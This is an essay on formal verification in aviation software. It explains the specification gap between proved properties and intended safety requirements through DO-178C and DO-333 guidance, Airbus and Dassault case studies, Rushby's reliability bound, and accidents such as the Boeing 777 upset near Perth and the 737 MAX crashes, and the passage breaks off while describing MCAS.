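# The specification gap: what avionics formal methods show about proofs of neural controllers

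## Requirements, proofs and the specification gap

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a circuit or a trained neural network has a particular property. An engineer writes the property in a language with exact mathematical meaning. A software tool then helps to prove that the property holds in every possible case, or finds a case in which it fails. Testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. Aircraft makers have applied such proofs to some software, and since 2011 DO-333, a supplement to the industry's software guidance, has allowed proofs to replace certain tests. Researchers have since applied the same methods to neural networks that steer or advise an aircraft, most often prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

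An aircraft can be unsafe even when a machine-checked proof about its neural controller is valid, because the property the engineers proved may differ from the safety property they intended. This difference is the specification gap. Civil aviation had to deal with it in conventional software long before anyone proposed using neural networks in aircraft. The question is what aviation learned and how much of it applies to software that nobody wrote line by line.

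### Formal methods and neural controllers

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure as one with three inputs: the system under verification, a model of its environment, and the property. The tool combines the system with the environment model and returns either a proof or a counterexample, meaning a concrete situation in which the property fails. One of their examples is a car with automatic emergency braking. The property is that, at all times, a moving car keeps more than some minimum distance Δ from every obstacle. In signal temporal logic, a notation for quantities that change over time, it reads roughly

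G [ moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ ]

where G means "at every moment". This is a formal property: given a record of the car's movements, there is no room for argument about whether the formula holds. There is plenty of room for argument about whether Δ is large enough on a wet road, and the proof does not settle that.

Cofer and Miller's *DO 333 case studies* applies three formal methods to one example, a dual-channel flight guidance system. The methods are theorem proving, in which software checks a logical deduction step by step; model checking, in which a tool explores all the states that a model of the system can reach; and abstract interpretation, in which a tool computes safe bounds on the values that a program's variables can take. They differ a good deal in the effort they take and the problems they can handle, but with any of them, the conclusion is about the property as written.

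A neural controller is a trained neural network whose outputs command or advise a physical system. In supervised training, a common method, developers choose the network's structure, collect example inputs paired with the outputs they want, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the average error over those examples. The trained network is a function from inputs to outputs, so an engineer can state a property of it much as for any other program, in the form "for every input that meets condition P, the output meets condition Q".

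### From hazard to executable code

Aircraft certification begins with the aircraft's functions, such as flight control or fuel management, rather than its code. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that engineers ask what would happen if each function failed. Failure includes misbehaving or acting when it should not, which is often worse than simply stopping. The guide for this hazard assessment is ARP 4761, an Aerospace Recommended Practice from SAE International. Engineers grade each failure condition by severity, from "no effect" to "catastrophic", which means that it would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

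Regulators require catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable", which engineers commonly take to mean about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby repeats one derivation of the figure, in which 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

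Once the hazards are known, the designers change the aircraft to remove them or reduce their effects, for instance by adding a backup. ARP 4754A covers this work. These changes can introduce new hazards, so the engineers must repeat the analysis. For example, a subsystem that detects and suppresses fires in the cargo hold may fail when the crew needs it, and its presence may create new dangers for the whole aircraft. The analysis continues down through systems and subsystems until it reaches components whose internal workings are no longer analysed for safety. For these components, the engineers write requirements and demand an implementation that is correct with respect to them.

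Software is one such component. The guidance by which civil aviation authorities accept it was DO-178B from 1992 and is now DO-178C. Developers first write high-level requirements. George Romanski, head of the verification company Verocel, explained these to Wong, in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the rest of the system. The developers refine them into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. A compiler turns the source code into the executable code that flies. For a fuel system, with invented details, the whole chain might look like this:

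| Step | Guidance | Fuel-system example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | ARP 4761 | An engine runs dry while other tanks still hold fuel |
| System requirements | ARP 4754A | Every engine has a supply of fuel as long as any usable fuel remains |
| High-level requirements | DO-178C | When a feeder tank runs low, the software moves fuel into it |
| Low-level requirements | DO-178C | If three successive readings are below 500 kg, set the valve command to "open" |
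| Source code | DO-178C | The programmer's statements that read the level and set the command |
| Executable code | DO-178C | The machine instructions on the aircraft's computer |

Developers must keep records that link each item to the one above it, so a reviewer can follow a system requirement down to the code and its tests. Some requirements, known in aviation as derived requirements, have no parent because they arise only during software design. Developers must send these back up to have their effect on safety checked.

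SAE International revised both of its documents in December 2023, as *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). The division of labour has stayed the same, and ARP4754B refers readers to DO-178C for software. Much of the literature still cites the older pair, as does the FAA's advisory circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which recognises ARP 4754A as an acceptable method.

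### Correct software and safe software

Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which shows that those requirements are the right ones. ARP4754B covers both for aircraft and systems. The software guidance is narrower. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, describes DO-178B as "not a safety standard" and as addressing verification but not validation. Software developers receive safety requirements from the system level, and their job is to implement them correctly.

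The split makes sense because the safety of software that moves fuel between tanks depends on the tanks, the pumps, the engines and the crew. Regulators have also learned from experience that many hazardous situations come from unanticipated interactions between systems thought to be separate. The FAA therefore certifies only complete aircraft or engines, where it can examine all the interactions.

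The split still doesn't explain why more evidence of correctness should make a failure less likely, a question Rushby thinks has had too little attention. DO-178B sorts software into levels by the worst failure it could cause. Developers must meet 66 objectives at Level A, which covers software that could contribute to a catastrophe, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. Nearly all of these objectives concern evidence of correctness, while the tolerable failure rates at system level are probabilities.

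Rushby's answer, which draws on earlier work by Littlewood and others, is to think about the chance that the software is perfect. Perfect software never suffers a safety failure, however long it operates. Perfection differs from correctness because people judge correctness against the requirements as written, and perfection against the requirements as they should have been. Since perfect software does not fail,

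P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

More assurance work lowers the first factor on the right, and therefore the bound on failure. The formula also helps show how much a formal proof contributes. A proof that the code meets its high-level requirements removes coding errors as a source of imperfection, but it doesn't remove errors in the requirements. If those errors account for most of the remaining imperfection, even a flawless proof will barely reduce the total.

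### The world, the specification and the requirement

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the logic behind this in a series of papers in the 1990s, culminating in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave sums up their position by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". A requirement describes how we want the world to be, and software interacts with the world at only a few points.

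*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile as its worked example. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The control software cannot detect a visitor entering or make anyone pay. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. So the programmers need a different statement that covers when to lock and unlock. To keep non-payers out, this statement relies on two facts about turnstiles: nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked.

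Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the general form in one line. Let W stand for the assumptions about the environment (Jackson's own letter is E), S for the specification of the software, and R for the requirement, which in a safety argument is the intended safety property. Then the engineers need

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by deduction from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world. W describes what is true whatever the software does. R describes what people want the software to bring about. In the aviation chain, S corresponds roughly to the high-level requirements and R to the properties in the system safety analysis. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds the condition that all the statements be consistent with each other. That matters more than it may seem, since anything at all follows from contradictory assumptions.

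A proof about a program shows that the program satisfies its specification, S. For the aircraft to be safe, the assumptions about the world, W, must also be true, W and S together must imply the requirements, R, and R must be the right thing to want. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, counts the deduction from W and S to R as part of verification, and notes that a tool could in principle check it, although engineers usually do so by hand, if at all. Validation covers whether W is true and R is adequate, and Easterbrook regards it as inherently subjective. "Subjective" may be too strong for W, since anyone can measure how a sensor behaves, but no measurement will show that the list of assumptions is complete.

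Easterbrook gives an aircraft example, which he credits to Jackson, of how a valid deduction can rest on a false assumption. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels are sending pulses. Two assumptions connect the specification to the requirement: the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The requirement follows logically from the specification and these assumptions, but the second assumption can be false because an aircraft can skim along a wet runway without its wheels turning. Investigators of a 1993 landing accident at Warsaw had reason to consider this possibility.

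Such errors are harder to find in longer arguments. Van Lamsweerde describes a car whose software releases the handbrake when the engine speed rises. This works if the engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator, and the driver presses it only to drive off. But air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the software may release the handbrake when the driver hasn't touched the accelerator.

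Deduction also cannot determine where to stop looking for the real requirement. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's concern is the turnstile, the admission of visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it is profits, the developers might recommend selling the land. In aviation, the hazard assessment has to settle this choice well before anyone writes a formula.

### How a valid proof can miss

The ways in which a proved property can fall short follow from this scheme, and a lift door is enough to illustrate them. Let R be that the doors open only when the car is standing at a floor. In Jackson's lift, a rising car trips the floor sensor 8.25 inches below the floor and coasts another 8 inches once the motor is off, so a controller that cuts the motor at the sensor's signal leaves the car a quarter of an inch short of level. Suppose S allows the "open" command only when the motor has been off for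 two seconds and the floor sensor is on. Suppose W holds that the doors open only on command, and that a car in this condition is standing at the floor. R follows. Now vary the details:

- Property too weak: the engineers leave out the two-second wait, and the doors can open while the car is still coasting.
- Property wrong or too strong: the doors may open only when the car stands within a tenth of an inch of level, which it never does, and the passengers stay inside.
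- False environment assumption: the floor sensor sticks in the "on" position, and a car that halts between floors opens its doors onto the shaft.
- Faulty translation into formal language: people wanted the doors shut whenever the car moves, but the formula only forbids an "open" command during motion, so a car may set off with its doors already open.
- Missing requirement: nobody wrote down that the doors must not close on a person standing between them.

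In each case, the engineers could have a valid proof that the software satisfies its property, but the faults would be found in different ways. An engineer who writes down W and R and tries to prove that W and S imply R will find the missing two-second wait, because the proof will fail. With the over-strict tenth of an inch, the proof would succeed, because doors that never open satisfy the requirement not to open in the wrong place. That fault appears only when somebody adds the requirement that passengers can get out.

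The stuck sensor leaves the logic intact, so it takes someone who knows how sensors fail to question the assumption. Jackson and Zave's partial defence against translation errors is to write beside each formal term a careful informal description of what it refers to in the world. A reader can then check whether "moving" means that the motor is on or that the car is in motion. Missing requirements are probably the hardest to catch, since there is no text to review. Finding them takes knowledge of lifts and passengers more than of logic. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise reports that validating requirements depends heavily on knowing the domain.

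These kinds overlap. One investigator might classify the stuck sensor as a false assumption, and another as a missing requirement that the controller check the sensor against a second source. The first classification leads to a more reliable sensor, and the second to a change in the software.

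## What the formal-methods supplement lets a proof replace

All the faults in the lift example can remain after a valid proof, so an authority that accepts proofs in place of tests needs rules about the work surrounding the proofs. For a long time, authorities had hardly any. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* explains that DO-178B mentioned formal methods as a possible "alternate method" and left the applicant to convince the authority. Airbus did so for the A380, though apparently not easily. In 2005 the joint American and European committee revising DO-178B decided to assign formal methods to a subgroup. Its members included people from Airbus, Dassault Aviation, Rockwell Collins, NASA and the regulators, and their text became DO-333.

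### What counts as a formal method

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) quotes DO-333's definition of a formal method as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis". The model can be any representation of the software that an engineer can analyse, such as a set of requirements, a design or the source code. It is formal if its notation has a mathematically defined syntax and semantics, so a diagram of boxes and arrows doesn't qualify unless the exact meaning of an arrow is defined.

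The analysis has to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who were members of the subgroup that wrote the draft supplement, describe it in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. Under the draft, applicants must show that their notation has an exact meaning, justify the soundness of their method, and describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. The soundness rule excludes some popular tools, such as bounded model checking, which finds many errors but cannot show that there are none because it only examines runs of a program up to a fixed length.

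Sound tools are limited in what they can do, which Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace to Rice's theorem. This result in computability theory implies that no automatic tool can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program is correct. A sound tool must therefore rely on some human help, handle only certain programs, or sometimes fail to confirm a correct program. The three classes of method in DO-333 are limited in different ways.

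In theorem proving, an engineer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Suppose the line x := x + 100 adds 100 kg to the fuel recorded for a tank, and the postcondition is x ≤ 1000. The tool works backwards from the postcondition and computes that x ≤ 900 must hold before the line runs. The proof succeeds if the precondition is x ≤ 850, which implies x ≤ 900, but fails if it is only x ≤ 950. The method can handle complicated properties, but engineers have to write the contracts, annotate loops, and sometimes guide the prover by hand.

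Model checking needs less guidance, but the number of states grows very fast. A system with 40 on/off variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion. Modern tools represent large sets of states compactly, but an engineer often still has to simplify the model before the tool can finish. The result then holds for the simplified model.

Abstract interpretation runs automatically on large programs because it tracks approximate values. If x lies between 0 and 10, a tool that keeps only a range for each variable computes that x − x lies between −10 and 10, because it doesn't record that both terms are the same number. If the program then divides by (x − x) + 1, the tool warns of a possible division by zero, although the divisor is always 1. False alarms like this don't hide real errors, but someone has to review each one.

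When engineers leave details out of a formal model, the result must still be what the supplement calls a conservative representation, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the thing it represents. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement* illustrates this with a controller for a source of electrical power. Input x turns the power on, input z turns it off, and a third input, y, can also turn it on. An engineer who deletes y from the model can prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false of the controller because y can turn the power on first. A conservative model would have to allow for the power coming on without x.

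Tools can also have hidden assumptions. In the avionics toolchain that Urban and Miné describe, some tools check what others assume. Frama-C, which proves contracts for C functions, assumes that the code has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée, an abstract interpreter, checks the whole program for these errors. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, so both results also hold for the executable code, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée must also establish. No tool in the chain can justify an assumption about the range of values from a fuel sensor, so the applicant needs evidence about the sensor itself.

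### Which objectives a proof can meet

Most of DO-178C's verification objectives concern either how an item in the chain from requirements to code compares with the item above it, or the quality of the item itself. Under DO-178B, engineers had to test the executable code but met the objectives for the other items by review and analysis. For requirements, design and source code, the supplement keeps the same objectives and lets engineers use formal analysis as the evidence. Brown and colleagues go through the objectives one by one, and each proof's assumptions limit what it can replace.

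| Objective | What a proof can show | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The item satisfies the one above it | Judging whether each derived requirement is right and has a reason to exist |
| Consistency | No two formal statements conflict | Resolving any conflict that the tool finds |
| Traceability | Each item is necessary to satisfy something above it | Tracing whatever the developers left informal |
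| Compatibility with the target computer | The software does not conflict with a formal description of the computer | Checking that description against the real computer |
| Conformance to standards | The text obeys the rules of the notation | Reviewing rules that no automatic checker covers |

Proof has a particular advantage with requirements that contain "always" or "never", which no finite set of tests can in general establish.

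Under the supplement, engineers who translate an informal requirement into a formula must show by review or analysis that the formula is a conservative representation of the original. The draft warned that this may be hard if the two are far apart, and that precision helps only if the formula keeps to the intent of the informal text. DO-333 therefore addresses the part of the specification gap between written English and formal notation, but a formula that faithfully translates a wrong requirement still passes the review.

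Executable code is harder, because engineers usually prove properties of the source code, and the compiler could then introduce an error. The applicant must therefore also show that the properties still hold after compilation. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests doing this with SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that supports contracts. Developers compile the contracts into the program as checks and run the integration tests. If the compiler had changed the program's meaning, at least one contract would very probably fail. They then run the same tests without the checks and compare the outputs. This gives strong evidence that the properties still hold, but the evidence comes from tests.

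Testing the executable code also remains mandatory. A proof can replace tests of the code against its requirements and tests for particular properties, such as the longest time a task can take or the most memory its stack can use. Brown and colleagues still expected testing to remain the primary means of verifying executable code.

### What unexecuted code reveals

Engineers who rely on tests must show they have tested enough. They first check that every requirement has test cases. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercised. The weakest measure counts the statements that ran. For Level A software, developers must meet a stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program opens a valve when "the tank is low" and "the pump is working",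 three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

Developers must write the tests from the requirements, without looking at the code for ways to raise coverage, so that gaps in coverage can reveal code no requirement calls for. Suppose the fuel software includes a branch that closes the valve whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and no requirement mentions the ground. No test will set that input, so the branch never runs during testing and the coverage report lists it as unexecuted.

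The engineers then have to explain why no test reached the branch. They may have forgotten a test case. The branch may be dead code, which is there by mistake and can't be reached, or deactivated code, which the developers deliberately left out of use in this version. It may be a defensive check for a situation that should never arise. Or the programmer may have known something about refuelling that nobody had written down, in which case the engineers have found a missing requirement.

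Coverage analysis can reveal a missing requirement only when somebody has written code for it. If neither the requirements team nor the programmer thought of a sensor that freezes, the program has no branch for it, and the tests can exercise every line without revealing the gap.

### Cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous

A proof doesn't execute the program, so structural coverage doesn't show whether the proof is sufficient. DO-333 replaces it with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot label cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous.

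"Cover" concerns the evidence for each requirement. A proved requirement needs no further test cases, but only under the proof's assumptions, such as a sensor reading between 0 and 5,000 kg. Engineers must know, understand and justify every assumption, which takes the effort they would otherwise have spent choosing test cases.

The completeness activity concerns the set of requirements as a whole. The requirements must state an output for every input condition, and for every output they must state the input conditions that lead to it. If the requirements for an output take the form of cases with conditions C₁ to Cₙ, a tool can check that

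C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ is true for every input, and Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ is false whenever i ≠ j.

Exactly one case always applies. According to Moy and Ledinot, this is enough to meet the requirement that every input condition have an output. For the reverse requirement, that every output have an input condition, a simple automatic check that each case mentions each output finds the obvious gaps, and a manual review checks for the rest.

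In an invented set of requirements for the same fuel valve, the command is "open" if three successive readings are below 500 kg and "closed" if all three are above 500 kg. The tool finds that readings of 490, 505 and 495 fit neither case. The engineers repair this omission by adding that the valve otherwise keeps its last command. The set now passes the check because it specifies an output for every combination of readings. But if the sensor freezes at 700 kg while the tank drains, all three readings are above 500 kg, so the command is "closed" and the engine runs dry. The check cannot show that this output is wrong for the actual state of the tank, or that the software needed input from a second sensor.

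Moy and Ledinot state that formal methods cannot handle the general problem of detecting all missing requirements, nor ensure that system safety is correctly captured at the software level. They also remark that errors in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. Four of the article's five authors worked at Airbus, Dassault, a tool vendor or a research laboratory active in this field, so they had little reason to understate what the methods can do.

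The dataflow activity looks for unintended dependencies. The developers state which inputs may influence each output, and an analysis compares this with the source code. It would catch the branch about being on the ground, since the valve command would depend on a signal absent from the requirements. The developers would then have to add the missing requirement or remove the code. If the stray branch used only permitted inputs, a proof against a complete contract should catch it, because the branch would produce a different output from the one the contract specifies. Together, the completeness and dataflow activities recover much of what structural coverage reveals about missing requirements, but like structural coverage, they cannot reveal anything absent from both the requirements and the code.

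That leaves extraneous code, which is code that matches no requirement. DO-333 calls for finding it by review or by analysis "other than formal". The reason, according to Moy and Ledinot, is that the limits of computation would make any tool precise enough to be practical miss some instances, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. The extraneous code left after the other activities is mostly unreachable code, which engineers look for by reading the program.

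In the draft that Brown and colleagues describe, applicants who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis. The subgroup also concluded that applicants could practically establish coverage of a software component by proof or by testing, but not yet by a mixture of the two. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement* raises the worry that few people used formal methods to look for unintended functions, and that without a workable substitute for structural coverage, applicants might do almost as much testing as before.

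### Proofs at Airbus and Dassault

The best-documented industrial use is older than the supplement. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that Airbus has used a technique called unit proof since 2002, under DO-178B. It replaces unit testing, in which engineers run each function separately. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as formal preconditions and postconditions. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies them. Unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A400M and the A350.

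These proofs cover the step from low-level requirements to source code. Airbus's high-level requirements stayed informal, and engineers tested the integrated software against them. Those tests also covered timing and the hardware. The engineers analysed the compiler's output separately. If a low-level requirement misstated a high-level one, the code could therefore still be proved to meet it, and reviewers or integration tests would have to find the mistake.

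Caveat can also miss errors between functions, because it proves each function separately and replaces any function it calls with a stand-in. If one function returns a weight in pounds and the programmer of another assumes it is in kilograms, the two functions can each satisfy their own requirements. Souyris and colleagues call such errors design bugs, and they were developing a technique called integration proof that analyses a group of functions together with everything they call.

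Airbus engineers met the aims of the coverage activities partly with tools and partly by hand. The prover checked that each contract specified a behaviour for all possible inputs. People reviewed the contracts to see that each output had an accurate property in every condition, and checked the source code for unreachable parts. Even so, Moy and Ledinot report less effort overall than for unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes. They give no figures for the reduction. Urban and Miné, drawing on a later account of avionics practice, say that solvers automatically discharge 95 percent of the proof obligations in unit proof and people help with the rest.

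Dassault Aviation tried proofs for a different purpose, on the digital flight control software of its Falcon business jets. From 2004, a group there worked on robustness, which is software's ability to keep operating correctly despite abnormal inputs. A code generator produces the C code from a graphical model, and the analyzed units averaged about 50,000 lines. Engineers stated a few hundred assertions in the model, mostly simple ranges such as the permitted arguments of a library function. Abstract interpretation in Frama-C proved about 85 percent of them, and the engineers used theorem proving for the rest.

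Dassault had found that tests of what happens when an internal assertion breaks were expensive and inconclusive, so its engineers had been justifying the assertions by hand. Moy and Ledinot present the proofs as an experiment in replacing robustness tests, but what they automated was this manual analysis. The set-up took an expert about a month, roughly as long as one round of the manual work, and each later software release saved about a month. People still had to review whether the list of assertions was complete. That was easier than reviewing a full set of requirements, since 90 percent of the assertions were ranges, which specify little of what the aircraft should do.

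### The Flight Guidance System

NASA expected companies and regulators to need more guidance than DO-333 contained, so in 2012 it commissioned a study that produced the case studies by Cofer and Miller of Rockwell Collins. Their common example is a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude with the values the crew wants and computes pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. The autopilot can carry out the commands, or the pilots can follow them on their displays.

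The software has two main parts. Mode logic determines which kind of guidance is active, such as holding a heading or capturing a selected altitude, and which kind is ready to take over. Control laws then compute the commands for the active mode. A dual-channel system has two copies of the software, one on each side of the cockpit. Normally one provides guidance while the other stays up to date as a spare, so the two have to agree on which one is providing guidance.

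An example like this is useful for comparing the tools because its parts are difficult for them in different ways. Mode logic consists largely of discrete states and switching rules, which a model checker can explore. Control laws involve long numerical calculations, and abstract interpretation can bound the values and look for overflows. Theorem proving can handle properties that are too general for either method, but it takes more human effort. Engineers could also apply each method to documents and objectives other than those in the report.

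The case studies show what evidence an applicant could submit for the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. Cofer and Miller state that the material does not represent a complete certification effort. In a real project, reviewers would still have work to do under DO-333 whichever method the applicant chose. With a theorem prover, they would compare the formal statements with the English requirements. With a model checker, they would also check whether any simplification of the model was conservative. After an abstract interpretation, someone would have to resolve the remaining alarms and confirm the assumed input ranges. None of this validates the requirements, although Rockwell Collins had earlier used 281 formal properties of a similar system to look for errors in requirements.

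### Certification since 2011

There is little public evidence of certification under DO-333 itself. In February 2017, five years after the supplement's adoption, Moy wrote that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and blamed the lack of a general consensus on how to apply it. Moy managed the SPARK product at AdaCore, which sells formal-methods tools, and would have had good reason to advertise a success. Moy also wrote that regulators in the United States and Europe looked favourably on applicants who used formal methods.

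Qualifying the tools was another obstacle. When developers rely on a tool's output in place of a check they would otherwise perform, they generally have to show that the tool is dependable enough for the purpose. A companion document, DO-330, covers this qualification process. Airbus had qualified Caveat and other tools under the older rules, but few makers of formal tools had been through the process. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study by Rockwell Collins, between 2014 and 2016, of whether qualification was feasible. NASA gave a parallel contract to Kestrel Technology.

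Urban and Miné's review shows that formal tools were in established use in avionics by 2021. They credit DO-178C and DO-333 with opening the way to certification by formal methods, but in describing that use they name no aircraft or certification project that earned credit under DO-333. Companies rarely publish their certification evidence, so one may well have earned that credit by 2026 without announcing it. The published results from the A380 and the Falcon don't show credit under DO-333 either, because both companies did that work under DO-178B. DO-333 includes the Airbus proofs among its examples, so their success helps explain why the committee wrote the rules and cannot also count as a test of them.

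## What avionics failures show about wrong requirements

Under DO-333, people still have to judge whether the requirements are right, so it matters how often wrong requirements cause failures in flight. Rushby judged in 2011 that essentially all failures of flight software were due to improper requirements and none to programming errors. The published cases mostly fit his view, but there are few of them. The share of failures due to requirements errors is also high partly because the industry is good at catching errors in code.

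### The evidence behind the claim

Rushby relied on official incident reports and on anecdotes. Companies don't publish their internal records, so outsiders learn about a software flaw only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates. The paper gives no count of incidents and no breakdown of their causes. The incidents it cites, some of which Rushby describes further in the slides for the same talk, include these:

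- In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London had a fuel emergency near Amsterdam.
- In August 2005, a Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth.
- In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an upset off Western Australia that caused serious injuries. Software meant to reject the effects of gusts on the angle-of-attack readings had let faulty values through.
- In May 2009, a Boeing 747 retracted the slats on its wings while taking off from Johannesburg, after false signals from its thrust reversers.

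Rushby calls some of the flaws egregious and wonders how the software passed DO-178B. One explanation he offers is that DO-178B alone is not a strong guarantee, and that the good record is due in large part to experienced companies and close oversight. Another is that the guidance works well for code but less well for requirements. On this view, the weak point is the step from the system requirements, written under ARP 4754A, to the high-level software requirements. DO-178B requires evidence that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, but errors still get through.

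Moy and Ledinot support the part of the claim that concerns code. They wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed any fatalities to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Their statement does not cover injuries, near misses, or deaths caused by software that faithfully implemented a bad requirement. Rushby went further in 2011, writing that nobody had ascribed any crash in passenger service to software error. Whether that was still true by the end of the decade depends on how one classifies the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

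### How likely certified software is to be imperfect

Software with a wrong requirement may run for years before it meets the situation that exposes the mistake, so a good safety record does not show directly how often requirements are wrong. Rushby's bound allows for this because it multiplies the probability that the software is imperfect by the probability that imperfect software fails.

A particular program either has a flaw or doesn't. To give it a probability of imperfection, Rushby suggests in his slides that we consider all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task, with the same amount of checking. The probability is the share of those programs that contain a flaw capable of causing a safety failure.

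Industries rely on the two factors to different degrees. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a protection system is imperfect, so they set the probability of imperfection to 1 and require enough random testing to show that the software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Rushby points out that if they accepted that careful development brings the probability of imperfection below one in ten, testing to one failure in a hundred demands would establish the same bound at much lower cost.

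Aviation can't rely on testing in this way, because checking a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 114,000 years. Instead, certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so safety depends entirely on the software being perfect. If the real failure rate of Level A software is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, as the absence of crashes might suggest, then DO-178B must be keeping the probability that the software is imperfect at about one in a billion.

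Rushby doubts this. The software involved in the incidents had flown for far less than a billion hours, so the failure rate of recent software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft makers also test complete systems and aircraft very heavily, although they claim no credit for it under DO-178B. Such testing could plausibly show that even imperfect software fails with a probability below 10⁻³. Putting these figures into the bound gives

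10⁻⁷ = 10⁻³ × P(imperfect), so P(imperfect) = 10⁻⁴.

On these figures, the Level A process leaves a one in ten thousand chance that the software is imperfect, 100,000 times as high as one in a billion. Rushby sets out both readings in his slides and says he doesn't know which is true.

Even one in ten thousand may be too favourable. Rushby acknowledges that the calculation is a sketch that mixes failures per hour with failures per demand. The answer also depends heavily on the guess that an imperfect program fails at a rate of 10⁻³. If a typical imperfect program failed only once in a million hours, the same overall rate of 10⁻⁷ would mean that one program in ten is imperfect. Failures this rare are plausible, since the 777 that pitched up near Perth had been flying for four years with flawed software and a broken sensor before the two caused any trouble.

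### The Boeing 777 near Perth

The flaw was in the 777's air data inertial reference unit, a computer that combines readings from several accelerometers and other sensors. It sends the results to the flight computer, the autopilot and other systems. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016) explains what happened, drawing on the Australian investigation.

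In June 2001, one of the accelerometers failed and began giving readings that were much too high. The unit detected the failure and stopped using the sensor. But the unit restarted whenever the aircraft's electrical system was restarted, and this masked the earlier failure. The masking had no effect until a second accelerometer failed on 1 August 2005, when the software began using the first one's readings again.

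The Malaysia Airlines aircraft was climbing through 36,000 feet on autopilot when it pitched up and climbed to 41,000 feet. Its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The crew returned safely to Perth. Four weeks later the FAA ordered airlines to install new software.

DeSalvo and Fogarty classify the case as a missing requirement, because nobody had specified which latches, counters and inputs the unit should initialise when it powers up in flight. Elsewhere in the report they call it a latent software error. They also state that the software complied with DO-178B.

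The two labels lead to different conclusions about whether a proof could have caught the error. If the requirements stated that the unit must never use a failed accelerometer, an attempt to prove that the code met this requirement would have exposed the error. If they stated only that the unit must ignore an accelerometer when it detects a failure, and didn't mention restarts, the code could have met the requirement in every case and still used the failed accelerometer four years later. The published account suggests that a requirement was missing, in which case a proof against the requirements as written would not have caught the error.

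### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are clearer examples, because the software appears to have done what its designers specified. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed the design. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. The new engines and housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal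 stabilizer on the tail.

MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and either angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

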